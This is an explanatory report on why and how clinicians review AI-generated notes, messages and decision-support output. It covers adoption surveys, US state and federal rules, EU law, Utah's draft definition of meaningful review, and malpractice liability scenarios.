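# Clinicians' review of AI output: why law and patient trust require it, and what it does to clinical work

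## AI output in clinical work and who checks it

In clinician review of AI output, a licensed health professional checks something an AI system has produced for one patient, such as a draft visit note, a reply to a patient's message, or a mark on a scan where the software has found a possible tumour. The clinician can accept the output, change it or discard it. "Clinician" here means anyone who provides direct patient care, including nurses and physiotherapists as well as doctors, as defined in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026).

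Such tools have spread quickly since about 2023, and clinicians are usually expected to check the output before it is used. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026). Medicine took the idea from engineering, where a "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The arrangement raises three questions: why law and patients' trust require the check, what it involves and how well it works, and what happens to clinical work when checking takes up more of the day.

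### What the software produces

Much of what clinicians now get from AI is text. Ambient scribe software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from the recording. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists other outputs these products can produce from the same conversation: a full transcript, a referral letter, a letter to the patient, clinical codes (standard labels for diagnoses and procedures in record systems), and suggested next steps such as a follow-up appointment. Other tools draft replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website or app, and the clinician edits and sends the reply. Others condense a patient's record, which may run to hundreds of pages, into a short summary for the clinician to read before a visit.

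Generated text has two main kinds of error. A hallucination is content that the source material does not support, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned. An omission is relevant information in the source that the output leaves out. How easily a clinician can spot either depends on what they already know. A doctor reading a scribe's draft soon after a visit can compare it with their memory of the visit. But a doctor usually reads the summary of a new patient's record instead of the record itself, so they can't see what was left out.

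Decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk score, an alert, a diagnosis or a treatment suggestion. It is older than the current wave of AI. The interview studies that Bogdanffy and colleagues reviewed go back to 2003, and the earliest covered systems without machine learning. Today a hospital's record system may recalculate each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. Image-reading software marks a suspected lung cancer on a chest X-ray. Clinicians can also type a question about a patient into a medical chatbot and get a likely diagnosis or a treatment plan.

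Toro-Tobon and colleagues give an example of what reviewing AI advice can involve. A specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the specialist goes along with the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. The specialist is free to override the tool, but this is much more trouble than agreeing with it, because the specialist then has to document the reasons, reassure the patient, and accept the risk that the tool was right, in which case treatment starts late and the specialist may be liable.

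Some tools also get much less scrutiny than others before they reach the clinician, and the clinician's check matters more when nobody else has examined the tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device, but hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores outside any regulation, and the generative AI in primary care is often an unregulated general-purpose product.

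### How many clinicians use it

Surveys of American physicians differ because they ask about different things, but the 2026 ones all find that more than half use AI at work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February, found that 72% used at least one kind of AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The Association's headline figure is 81%, but that adds 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The list of uses also grew from 15 to 17 between the two surveys, which may explain a little of the rise.) The most common uses were these:

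| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

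Diagnosis is the use that gets most of the public attention, but it ranks last. The use of AI for chart summaries more than doubled in two years, and missing facts are harder to spot in these summaries than in any other output.

By November more than half of US physicians said they used AI every day, and their use was moving from paperwork towards clinical questions. Vaidya (2026) reports these findings in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, from a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors. There is less data on nurses, but Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* put daily use of generative AI in 2026 at 44% of nurses and 52% of doctors. Both companies sell AI tools to clinicians, so their figures should be read with some caution, although the two figures for doctors are similar.

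Usage logs don't rely on self-report. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' medical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of research published in JAMA. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the same research, adds that 556,200 of the roughly 952,000 clinicians were physicians and that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field, where it is harder for the clinician to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. The researchers did not test the answers, so the study does not show how often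 the platform was wrong.

Hospital figures are a looser measure because they count what is installed. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found ambient scribes in 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that used record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, in June 2025. A hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had a scribe or was still installing one, so the figure could include hospitals where few doctors had ever used it. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reported 48% adoption at Stanford Health Care, where executives had expected 30% at this stage. Risk scores, a form of predictive AI, have been around longer. According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, a federal data brief found predictive AI in the record systems of 71% of US hospitals in 2024.

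British general practitioners (GPs) had adopted AI less widely, at least in the summer of 2025. The Nuffield Trust's *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?* reported that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI in their clinical practice. Of those, 57% used it for notes and documentation, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper.

### One note, from recording to record

The stages an AI scribe's note goes through show where the clinician is involved. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* is guidance for staff in England. Hospitals elsewhere may organise the work differently, but the stages are similar wherever the software works the same way.

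At the start of the appointment, the clinician tells the patient that an AI scribe will be running, and the patient can refuse it. The software records the conversation, transcribes it, and condenses the transcript into a note or letter. Errors can occur at each stage. The software may transcribe a word wrongly, or transcribe it correctly but misinterpret the context. At this point nobody has checked the note or letter, and it has not entered the patient's record.

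The clinician then reads the draft, which NHS England tells staff to do every time they use the tool, and soon enough after the appointment for the review to be meaningful. The clinician corrects mistakes and removes accurate details that do not belong in the record, such as something the patient said about a relative. If the AI scribe has translated the consultation from another language, the draft may need a second reader who understands that language. The note goes into the record only after this review. The clinician is responsible for its accuracy, and NHS England suggests adding a line saying that a scribe helped to write it and a professional has reviewed it.

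Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion is good for privacy, but it also makes the clinician's check close to final, because nobody can later compare the note with what the patient said. An invented symptom that the clinician missed will look like any other sentence in the record, and the next doctor will have no particular reason to doubt it.

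Decision support output, such as a sepsis score, appears on the screen without anyone's signature or approval. The clinician reviews it by deciding whether to order a blood test, start antibiotics, or carry on as before. A human is still in the loop in the sense that treatment requires a person's order. But a clinician who doesn't act on an alert may leave no record of having considered it, which makes this kind of review much harder for others to observe.

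### Review and monitoring

Clinician review deals with one output for one patient. System monitoring, usually by a hospital, developer or regulator, measures how a tool performs over many cases. NHS England's guidance for organisations that adopt AI scribes assigns the two to different people. Users review and approve each output before any further action. The organisation audits its clinical documents and examines incident reports, and the supplier monitors the product after sale. NHS England wants the organisation to collect and analyse its data independently of the manufacturer.

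Clinicians' review of each draft and hospital audits catch different errors, so neither can replace the other. If an AI scribe drops the word "not" from a sentence about chest pain, only the clinician who reads the draft can correct it in time to help that patient. An audit three months later would be too late. A scribe may also make more mistakes with patients who have certain regional accents, a weakness that NHS England warns about. A doctor who sees a few such patients a week will correct their notes one at a time and may never notice the pattern, but a hospital that compares error rates across thousands of notes has a fair chance of finding it.

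A human in the loop reviews an AI output before it takes effect, but a clinician can also review it afterwards. The harm from checking late depends on how serious the error is and whether anyone can still undo it. Some radiology software moves a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the top of the reading list before any radiologist has looked at it. If the software is wrong, other patients wait somewhat longer, and the radiologist corrects the error on opening the scan. If a draft message to a patient gives a wrong dose, a nurse who reads it before it goes out can delete the mistake, but one who reads it the next morning has to phone and hope that the patient has not taken the tablets.

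### How this differs from checking a trainee

Clinicians have long checked other people's work. Senior doctors countersign trainees' notes, radiologists review junior colleagues' readings, and most doctors have at some point repeated a potassium test because the result did not fit the patient. Some of the habits behind those checks work poorly for checking AI output.

Clinicians have far more AI output to check than trainees' work. Bruce reports that Stanford's AI scribes had passed a million consultations by June 2026, and each one produced a draft for somebody to read. A supervisor has a handful of trainees and learns which of them forget to ask about allergies. How well a note is written is also a poorer guide to its accuracy when AI wrote it. A trainee who has not understood a case tends to write a vague or muddled note, so the supervisor can tell that something is wrong, but a language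 model can describe an invented finding in the same tidy clinical prose as a true one. Laboratory staff test their machines against samples of known value, and the results come with reference ranges, but a clinician checking a paragraph of patient history has no such range to compare it with.

A supervisor can also ask the trainee what the patient's abdomen felt like. A chatbot will answer a follow-up question, but it never examined the patient, and its answer needs the same check as its earlier output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) observes that clinicians often have little insight into how an AI tool reached its conclusion. The agency describes their role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer, and it doubts that people are always consistent reviewers, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

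A trainee who makes a mistake can also answer for it by explaining it to the patient, apologising, and facing discipline. Software cannot do this in any way that a patient or a medical board would recognise. Its developer may have to deal with a regulator or a court, but has never met the patient and does not sign the note. The clinician signs it, and most of the legal rules attach to that signature.

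## Laws and professional rules that require review

Few laws in force require a clinician to check each AI output. Texas has one for medical records that practitioners create with AI, and Illinois has one for therapists' treatment plans. Most other rules apply to organizations rather than individual clinicians. Developers have to build software that a clinician is able to check, European hospitals will have to put a competent person in charge of it, and in many US states a health insurer can't refuse to cover treatment based on an algorithm alone. Doctors' duty to check comes mainly from their licence and existed before any of the software.

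### What a doctor's licence requires

US state medical boards license and discipline doctors but have no authority over software. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), worked within that limit in its April 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the policy, a doctor who chooses to use an AI tool is responsible for that use and should answer for any harm, and boards should look more closely at the doctor the more the tool's work resembles the practice of medicine.

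The policy puts more weight on a doctor's reasons than on the act of checking. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care (what a reasonable clinician would have done), even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why and be prepared to defend the choice. The reason should generally be that the AI's advice would have fallen below the standard. The record has to show how the doctor used the output in both cases, but only disagreement requires a written justification, which adds a little to the paperwork that already makes overriding a tool more trouble than agreeing with it.

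Some tools are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached an answer. FSMB does not want to ban them, but it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool produced its answer and to explain why following or ignoring that answer met the standard of care. Explaining why a treatment suited the patient is ordinary clinical reasoning, but most doctors could probably do little more than guess how a language model arrived at its suggestion.

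Doctors are also still responsible for reviewing records they create with AI and making sure they are accurate. From 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were common, boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions on inadequate record-keeping.

An article on the legal site JD Supra counts the policy among the nonbinding guidance that organisations have issued while legislation lags. But the federation's members are the boards that discipline doctors, and a board would probably know the policy if a doctor had to explain an AI note they hadn't read.

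The 2024 policy treats AI as a doctor's tool. Where software diagnoses or prescribes with no doctor involved, a board may have no licensee to discipline. In May 2026 the federation set up a group to work on this problem (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). On 8 December it was calling for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services itself, such as diagnosis or prescription renewal (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). These recommendations would not affect anyone until individual state boards adopted them.

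The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, applies its general standards to their use of AI. Those standards, *Good medical practice*, have been in force since January 2024 and require a doctor's records to be clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note is therefore responsible for what it contains, and the Council advises that doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. A doctor who seriously breaches the standards can lose their registration. NHS England's instruction to read every scribe draft is more specific, but it is health service guidance, not a condition of registration.

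The World Medical Association calls for a "physician in the loop" who keeps ultimate clinical responsibility even when a team of different professionals delivers the care. That would seem to make a doctor answerable for AI drafts that a nurse has checked. The association's statement has no legal force, and national regulators decide how to divide responsibility within a team.

### Four state laws in force

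Since the start of 2025, California, Texas and Illinois have written review of AI output into law. The four laws below all rely on a licensed person but give that person quite different roles.

| Law | Who must comply | What a person must review | What counts as review | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | AI-generated messages to patients about their health, unless the message carries a disclaimer | A licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message | Action against the facility's licence, or by the medical board against a doctor |
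| California SB 1120 (January 2025) | Health insurers and health plans | Decisions to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | A qualified clinician decides, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances | Penalties from the state's insurance regulators |
| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | All records created with AI | Review that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |
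| Illinois therapy law (August 2025) | Therapists and companies that offer therapy | Treatment plans and recommendations that AI generates | A licensed professional reviews and approves them | Up to $10,000 per violation |

Under AB 3030, a clinic can send an AI-written message about a test result without human review if the message tells the patient that AI wrote it and explains how to reach a person. The clinic can omit this disclaimer if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. Lawmakers wanted to promote transparency with patients, according to *The AI Landscape* (2024), an overview by the law firm Hooper Lundy. But the exemption for reviewed messages works against that aim, because a patient who gets one has no way of knowing that software drafted it. The law also doesn't define how carefully the provider has to read,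 so a doctor who skims a draft for three seconds before sending it could argue that they had read and reviewed it.

Texas has the broadest review duty, covering all records created with AI. It also requires practitioners to tell patients that they use AI. But the review duty is a condition for using AI in diagnosis, so a doctor who uses an AI scribe only to write up the visit could argue that it doesn't apply. The medical board's general rules on accurate records would still cover that doctor. The law works best when the practitioner already knows the facts. It is less clear how a practitioner could verify an AI summary of a 300-page chart "consistently" with a records standard without reading most of the chart.

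Illinois is the strictest of the three states because it bars AI from conducting therapy with a client or detecting a client's emotions, even if a therapist reads every exchange afterwards. AI may handle administrative work such as scheduling and may draft a treatment plan for a therapist to approve. California allows an AI message about a patient's health to be sent unread if it is labeled, but Illinois does not accept a label as a substitute for the therapist.

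Utah has had an AI disclosure law since May 2024, with a separate standard for health professionals and other licensed occupations. The law does not regulate how they use generative AI, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*, so it imposes no duty to review AI output. A state office has since drafted a much more demanding proposal, which legislators could take up in 2027.

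All these statutes face some risk from the federal government. In an AI task force report, the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) lists an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to take legal and other action against state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so clinicians have to comply with the state statutes unless a court or Congress intervenes.

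### Insurers can approve by machine but need a person to refuse

SB 1120 is one of many laws on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker*, updated in May 2026, lists more than a dozen states where a clinician has to make or approve a refusal. Many of these laws, including Rhode Island's from 2017 and Kentucky's from 2019, are older than the current software and don't mention AI. They still prevent insurers from leaving refusals to an algorithm, because they require a doctor's decision.

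Some states allow automated approvals. Illinois lets an "accredited automated process" certify that a treatment is medically necessary, and Washington State lets insurers approve requests by algorithm if the system takes account of the patient's circumstances and the insurer periodically reviews its performance. It is sensible to require less review of approvals, because a wrongly approved scan wastes the insurer's money, while a wrong refusal may leave a cancer untreated.

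The newer laws also regulate how AI is used and monitored. Nebraska's, in force since January 2026, bars reviewers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or modify care, and lets the state audit their systems at any time. Maryland requires insurers to audit their own tools every quarter. Washington now requires reports on the percentage of denials that involved AI. These audits and reports could reveal that an insurer's doctors sign every denial the software proposes, which a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would not detect.

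There is some evidence that clinicians' review changes decisions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is piloting AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The figures don't show that the clinicians were right each time, but the clinicians clearly did more than sign off on the AI's decisions. The companies that run the software earn part of their fee from savings on denied care, which gives the public another reason to want clinicians to review its decisions.

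### The FDA asks whether a doctor can check the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some of the software that advises clinicians. According to the Minnesota Medical Association, the exemption covers software that makes clinical recommendations professionals will not primarily rely on, but not software that processes images.

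The statute sets four conditions, and software has to meet all of them to escape regulation as a device:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

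A program might suggest a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. If it shows the guideline, the patient's age and the kidney test result it used, the doctor can work through the same steps and may reach a different answer. The doctor can't do this if the program reports only "high stroke risk, start treatment". A program that finds the irregular heartbeat in a heart tracing is a medical device even if it shows how it reached its result, because it analyses a signal.

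In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how its logic works, and how well it performed in testing. The agency has also treated software for urgent decisions as unsuited to the exemption, because a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to study the software's reasoning.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that offered one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Guidance is not law, and the FDA could change it again. The revision makes the fourth condition more important, because a doctor who sees only one suggestion is not prompted to consider others.

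The test applies only to the developer. It concerns whether clinicians could review the software's output, and nobody has to show that they do. A developer whose software fails the test usually needs FDA clearance before selling it, and the FDA can take action against a company that sells without clearance. If the software passes, the developer can sell it without FDA review. The exemption therefore removes the regulator's review on the assumption that a doctor will review the output.

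The fourth condition is especially hard to apply to language models. A chatbot can list studies that support its advice, but the list may not reflect how the model produced its answer. A doctor who checks every reference may therefore review the evidence for the recommendation without reviewing the model's reasoning. Whether that meets the condition depends on how strictly the FDA reads "basis".

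### Reviewers will get less information from developers

Hospitals have also had information about predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, from disclosures by software developers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic record software, has since January 2025 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and its known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic. In a letter about the rule, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. The rule was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records, according to The Regulatory Review's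 *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 that abolishes the model cards from 28 December and ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. ONC had first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC kept its plan to abolish the model cards.

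ONC's main argument was, plausibly, that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert is not going to read about the training data. But most of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose tools and monitor their safety. If a hospital knows that a developer trained a sepsis score only on adults, it can switch the score off on the children's ward, or at least warn the staff there. Otherwise, each nurse has to work out from individual patients that something is wrong with the score, which could take a long time.

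Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that buys a large vendor's standard package has less bargaining power.

Hospitals also need some of this information to obey a federal rule against discrimination, 45 CFR 92.210. Under the rule, health providers and insurers that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital, must not discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The law firm Benesch notes that the wider rule took effect in July 2024 and that the health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces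 it. In the worst case, a provider can lose its federal funding.

Clinician review is a poor way to meet this duty. For years the standard formula for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Each result looked plausible to the doctor reading it, so a hospital could find the problem only by asking what went into the formula or by comparing groups of patients. After 28 December hospitals will still be responsible for discrimination by their tools, but developers will no longer have to tell them what data a tool was trained on.

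### European duties on hospitals start in 2027 and 2028

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on both the developers and the users of "high-risk" AI. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026 and the rest in August 2027, according to *Healthy AI*, a review by the law firm Sheppard. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

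The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need outside certification, including most diagnostic software. An AI scribe that only writes up a consultation probably falls outside both groups.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a psychological weakness that the Act, unusually for a law, mentions by name. A developer can meet that last requirement with an on-screen warning, but there is little reason to think a warning alone makes anyone more careful.

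Article 26 binds the "deployer", which in medicine is usually the hospital or practice. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies, which in many countries include most hospitals.

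Neither article requires a clinician to check every output. A hospital might satisfy Article 26 by having a radiologist read each scan that the software has marked or, if the level of risk allows it, by having a trained supervisor watch a system that handles routine cases on its own. The requirement to provide "support" may matter most in practice. A hospital that gives a competent reviewer 400 outputs to check in a shift would struggle to show that it had supported the reviewer.

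These duties may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate reform of device law, to move medical devices to a section of the Act's product list where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. The EU could then write oversight requirements into device law instead. Unless that proposal passes, hospitals should plan for the duties to start in August 2028.

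Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are narrow for health data, where the organisation generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

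A doctor who reads an AI suggestion and then chooses a treatment has made the decision, but the position is less certain if the doctor approves whatever the software proposes. European data protection regulators have said that human involvement must be more than token, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Nobody yet knows how far this reasoning extends to medicine, but it gives some cause for concern to a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow a risk score.

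Britain has rewritten its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, now in force. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept them tighter for health data. Whether a British hospital has made a solely automated decision can therefore depend on what counts as "meaningful", which the Act only partly defines.

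### Utah's draft defines meaningful review

Utah has drafted the most detailed answer so far. On 24 November 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with state representative Dave Shallenberger, published proposed language for the 2027 legislative session. The proposal has no bill number, and the office has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the proposal.

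The draft divides clinical AI into three classes, according to how far a system can go before a clinician steps in:

- An **assistive** system offers a draft note or a possible diagnosis, and a licensed provider has to decide before any clinical action follows.
- A **directive** system carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under a written protocol that has been approved in advance.
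- An **integrated autonomous** system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Most tools in ordinary use look assistive. A clinician has to sign an AI scribe's draft, and a sepsis score has no effect until someone orders a test. Software that moves a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's list is harder to classify, because it acts before anyone has looked at the scan. Its class would depend on whether reordering a queue is a clinical action.

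Review is meaningful, under the draft, when a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not qualify:

1. Checking only a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran, or that a form is complete.
4. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
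5. Leaving the review to someone who is overloaded or rushed, or who has too little information to judge each output.

Sampling and late checks can help find patterns of error, but Utah would not let a hospital count them as review of an individual patient's output. The fourth exclusion would catch a messaging tool that sends its draft after an hour unless the doctor cancels it. A busy doctor approves these messages by doing nothing, and the log looks the same whether the doctor read the draft and liked it or never opened it.

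The fifth exclusion is the most ambitious because it makes the hospital's staffing part of the definition. Every other rule described here requires that a qualified person reviewed the output or was able to. Utah's draft would also require that this person had a realistic chance of finding a mistake. The exclusion's phrase "too little information" matters more now that HTI-5 is abolishing the model cards, and the draft would require hospitals to obtain that information themselves before using a tool.

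Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract between the company and the state that requires regular audits and can reduce penalties. To get one, a company has to supply a demonstration version for officials to test, and the state brings in outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes one company that already renews prescriptions under such an agreement, with doctors checking a sample of about 10% after an initial period.

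If a hospital buys an ordinary diagnostic assistant and gives its doctors 20 seconds per case, their review is not meaningful on a literal reading of the draft. The hospital may then be running an autonomous system without an agreement, even though a better-staffed hospital uses the same software. This seems right if the purpose is to protect patients. It would be hard to enforce, though, because someone would have to decide how many outputs are too many, and the answer is surely different for a two-line message and a cancer diagnosis.

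The draft would also require hospitals to record, for each AI tool, which version is running, which class it belongs to, which patients it is for, and who may act on its output. They would also have to record when a clinician must review or overrule it, whom to tell when it fails, and who is legally responsible. Hospitals could not require staff to use a tool as a condition of employment, so a nurse who thought the workload made proper checking impossible could refuse to use it. The state would enforce these rules through the hospital's licence. The draft also contains new malpractice rules for clinicians who act on a wrong output.

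Congress may take a different approach. Nonalgorithmic notes that Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Utah would allow such AI only under its supervised agreements.

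## Malpractice liability when the AI or the clinician is wrong

Fines and licence suspensions do not compensate patients, so a patient who wants money for a missed tumour or a wrong dose has to sue, usually for negligence. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that there are few precedents on how AI changes such a case, at least in radiology, so lawyers mostly have to apply existing rules to cases involving AI.

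### What a patient has to prove

In the United States and England, a negligence claim has four parts:

1. Duty: the clinician owed the patient reasonable care. A radiologist owes it even to patients they never meet.
2. Breach: the clinician fell below the standard of care.
3. Causation: the patient would probably have avoided the injury if the clinician had met the standard.
4. Harm: the patient suffered an injury that money can compensate.

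The patient has to show that all four are more likely true than not, and most disputes are about breach and causation. If a doctor misses a lung cancer that had already spread too far to treat, the family may prove breach and still lose, because an earlier diagnosis would not have saved the patient.

A bad result does not prove breach of duty, because a careful doctor can still be wrong. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts decide whether a doctor was in breach. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. Since the 1997 case *Bolitho*, that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a judge can find that a whole group of doctors is out of date. American courts also rely on expert witnesses to explain what a competent doctor would have done, though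 the details vary by state.

Doctors have no settled practice on AI yet, so each side in a lawsuit can probably find a respectable expert to support it. But as the software improves, it will get harder to defend a doctor who ignores it. Berz cites studies in which AI beat experts at reading mammograms and at finding ovarian cancer on ultrasound. In 2019 the legal scholar Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines demonstrably better at diagnosis than they are.

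Berz thinks better average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use or rely on AI. A tool can be more accurate overall and still do worse for a minority group, and a doctor who can't see how it reached its answer can't tell whether it suits a particular patient. Berz would have courts find a duty only where an institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. A judge could decide otherwise. English courts have already been willing to question doctors who did not use an available test when there was a small chance of serious harm.

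### Four ways it can turn out

Suppose a patient has a CT scan after a fall. The hospital's software checks the scan for bleeding in the brain, and a radiologist reads it.

If the software correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist agrees, the patient gets the right treatment and has nothing to sue over, even if the radiologist approved the flag without looking at the scan, because the carelessness did no harm. A medical board could still object, since under the FSMB's policy doctors should have a reason for following AI even when the patient does well.

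There is also no claim if the software flags a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist rightly dismisses it, because the patient isn't harmed. Clinician review exists to produce this result, but judges and juries see only the cases in which review failed.

If AI software finds nothing, the radiologist agrees, and there is a bleed, the patient may have a claim. A court would ask whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen the bleed on this scan. The software's mistake is a weak excuse, because the radiologist had the same images and was responsible for reading them. If the bleed was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it, the radiologist did not breach the duty of care, whether or not AI was used. The court might also ask whether the radiologist knew that the software tends to miss small bleeds. It would also ask whether earlier treatment would have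 prevented the injury.

These questions are harder to answer when the clinician has less to look at. If an AI tool recommends a drug dose based on an old kidney test, the doctor may not know which test result the tool used. If an AI scribe drops a symptom and the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can show what the patient said. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep information under its control. That would give clinics a reason to keep recordings longer than they would if privacy were their only concern.

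The most awkward case for the radiologist is when the software correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag. The court would ask whether a reasonable radiologist who knew about the flag would have done the same. The flag does not prove breach, since competent radiologists would dismiss most flags from software that raised ten false alarms for every real bleed. But the patient's lawyer would have a time-stamped record that the hospital's own software found the bleed, and would ask what the radiologist did about it. A note giving the reason for the dismissal, or a second opinion from a colleague, would help the defence a good deal. English courts already expect an explanation from a doctor who departs from an official guideline, according to Berz, and they might come to expect one from a doctor who overrides a tool the hospital has endorsed.

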